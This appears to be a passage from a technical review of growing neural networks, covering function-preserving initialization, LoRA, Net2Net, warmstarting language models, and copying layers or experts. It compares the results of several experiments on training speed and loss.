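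Even a perfect match at initialization does not show that a model will learn correctly. A LoRA model with both factors at zero passes this test but never changes during training. A program also passes if it leaves the new weights out of the list of weights to update, uses an unsuitable learning rate, or averages the loss incorrectly. Checking the gradients helps detect the zero factors and the omitted weights. In a standard LoRA model, B should have a nonzero gradient on the first step and A on the second, and both matrices should then change.

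### Whether starting equal improves training

Chen and colleagues tested widening on ImageNet with the image-recognition network Inception. They trained a narrower version, with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, and widened it to the standard size. The widened network and a randomly initialized one reached the same final accuracy, but the widened network came close to it after 3 million training steps, while the other needed about 2 million more. These figures exclude the steps used to train the narrow network, so the saving applies only if that network has already been trained.

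In *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared growing a trained network with training from scratch on CIFAR-10. They inserted one zero-output block into a trained ResNet and continued training to convergence. They also trained the same final architecture to convergence from random weights.

| Final network | Test loss, from scratch | Test loss, grown |
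|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | 0.3045 | 0.2589 |
| ResNet-11 | 0.2874 | 0.2626 |
| ResNet-12 | 0.2822 | 0.2580 |
| ResNet-13 | 0.2948 | 0.2510 |

The grown networks had a lower test loss in all four cases, by 11.8% on average. Average training losses were similar, at 0.0066 for the grown networks and 0.0072 for the others, so the inherited starting point did not trap the grown networks in a poor solution. But the grown networks had also received more training in total, and the paper did not match the amount of computation. It also did not test a form of growth that changes the function, so the lower test loss can't be attributed to the functions being equal at initialization.

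Liu and colleagues also prove that equality at initialization does not guarantee any improvement. For the blocks they study, a small first step can lower the loss only if the gradient for the block's zeroed output matrix is nonzero. In their experiments, the gradient signal inside the network shrank as the network got deeper, and once it was close to zero, adding more layers helped little.

#### What growth adds

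Adding many weights to a network may at first give it only a few new ways to change its outputs. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, enlarged a language model from 253 million to 857 million weights by adding 36 gated blocks to its 12 layers. The largest difference between the old and new logits on a test batch was 0.00. Lok then calculated how the outputs would respond to a small change in each gate. All 36 responses were independent of one another and of a sample of the changes that the old weights could produce. Disabling a quarter, half or three quarters of the new blocks reduced the number of independent responses to 27, 18 or 9. So at the start, about 604 million new weights gave the model only 36 new directions in which its outputs could change, one per gate. The other new weights become useful once the gates open.

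In a second version, Lok set the last matrices of each block to zero instead of using gates. The count was 0 at the start and 36 after training. These blocks could learn even when the count was 0. Lok's count is based on each block's output, which is zero at first, but the zeroed matrices still receive gradients.

The new directions survived further training, but the model no longer computed its old function. Lok froze the original weights and trained only the new blocks on a collection of books. The model's perplexity on its original Wikipedia text rose from 25.9 to over 92, so it predicted that text much less well. After further training on program code, its perplexity on the books rose from 28 to 481. The count was still 36 in both cases. These results come from one base model, and Lok has not shown that a higher count leads to better performance.

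#### Growing without preserving the function

Li and colleagues found that breaking equality at initialization usually does no lasting harm in LoRA, which suggests that the equality is not necessary. They started both A and B at nonzero random values, which adds noise to the pretrained weights. With a suitable amount of noise, accuracy after fine-tuning was no worse, and training was less sensitive to learning rates that were too small.

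Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, question the requirement for growing whole models. Warmstarting means initializing a large model from a smaller trained one. Their method pads each weight matrix with zeros to the larger size, shrinks the old weights and adds noise:

```
new weights = 0.4 × (old weights, padded with zeros) + noise
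```

This changes the function. The team compared the new method with Net2Net and with training from scratch, using GPT-2-style language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion weights and 10, 20 or 30 tokens of training text per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, the new method learned faster and reached a lower loss than training from scratch at sizes up to 1.2 billion weights. It also beat Net2Net at sizes up to 610 million, the largest in that comparison. With the largest training budgets, models trained from scratch eventually overtook those grown with Net2Net.

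The new method's advantage shrinks as the large model gets bigger relative to the small one, and beyond some ratio, training from scratch is at least as good. Mallik and colleagues recommend doubling the size as a safe default, and found the gains most reliable at or below 20 tokens per weight. Their main comparison excludes the compute used to train the small model.

Net2Net did better in some of their other experiments. On a regression task with simple networks, it beat training from scratch over a clear range of budgets, although the new method did so over a larger range. Net2Net also performed best when they reused the small network's learning rate and other settings unchanged, which matters to anyone who can't tune a large model. That advantage mostly disappeared when they adjusted the settings to the new width by a standard set of rules.

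The study is good evidence that language models don't need an equal start, but weaker evidence that an equal start does harm, because the two methods also differ in how they copy, shrink and perturb the weights. In a separate comparison of simple growth methods, every version returned to the small model's loss within a few steps. An equal start would have saved only those steps, while noise and shrinking had a larger effect on the rest of training.

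Copying whole layers also changes the function. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to copy layers in mixture-of-experts models. Stacking repeats the whole sequence, so that layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while interposition repeats each layer in place, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The immediate loss of accuracy was small with both methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of current language models, in which each layer makes only a limited change to the signal, so a second copy does little damage. They expect a much larger drop in older designs that normalize the signal after each residual addition.

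How the function changes still matters. In well-trained models, the average size of the weights increases from layer to layer. Stacking interrupts this pattern by putting an early layer after a late one, while interposition preserves it. Interposition gave better results once the small model had been trained on about 20 tokens per active weight.

In their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues grew a model from 17 to 70 billion weights in two steps, over a total of a trillion tokens. It averaged 64.17% across a set of benchmarks, 6.18 points more than a model trained from scratch with the same computation as the growth stages. That comparison again leaves out the computation used to train the original model. When they counted all the computation, in experiments that grew a model from 3 to 6 billion weights, growth was about as good as training from scratch or slightly better. It did worse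 if they enlarged the model very late, when little of the planned computation remained.

The same study includes a growth method in which the enlarged model initially computes almost the same function as the original. The method doubles the number of experts by copying them, doubles the number that each token uses, and adds noise of about 1% to the copies. Without the noise, the outputs would be unchanged, but the copies would receive identical gradients. The noise raised benchmark accuracy by about 1%. Copying experts preserved accuracy better at the moment of growth than copying layers did, but after further training the models with copied layers generally scored higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that new experts need longer to specialize.
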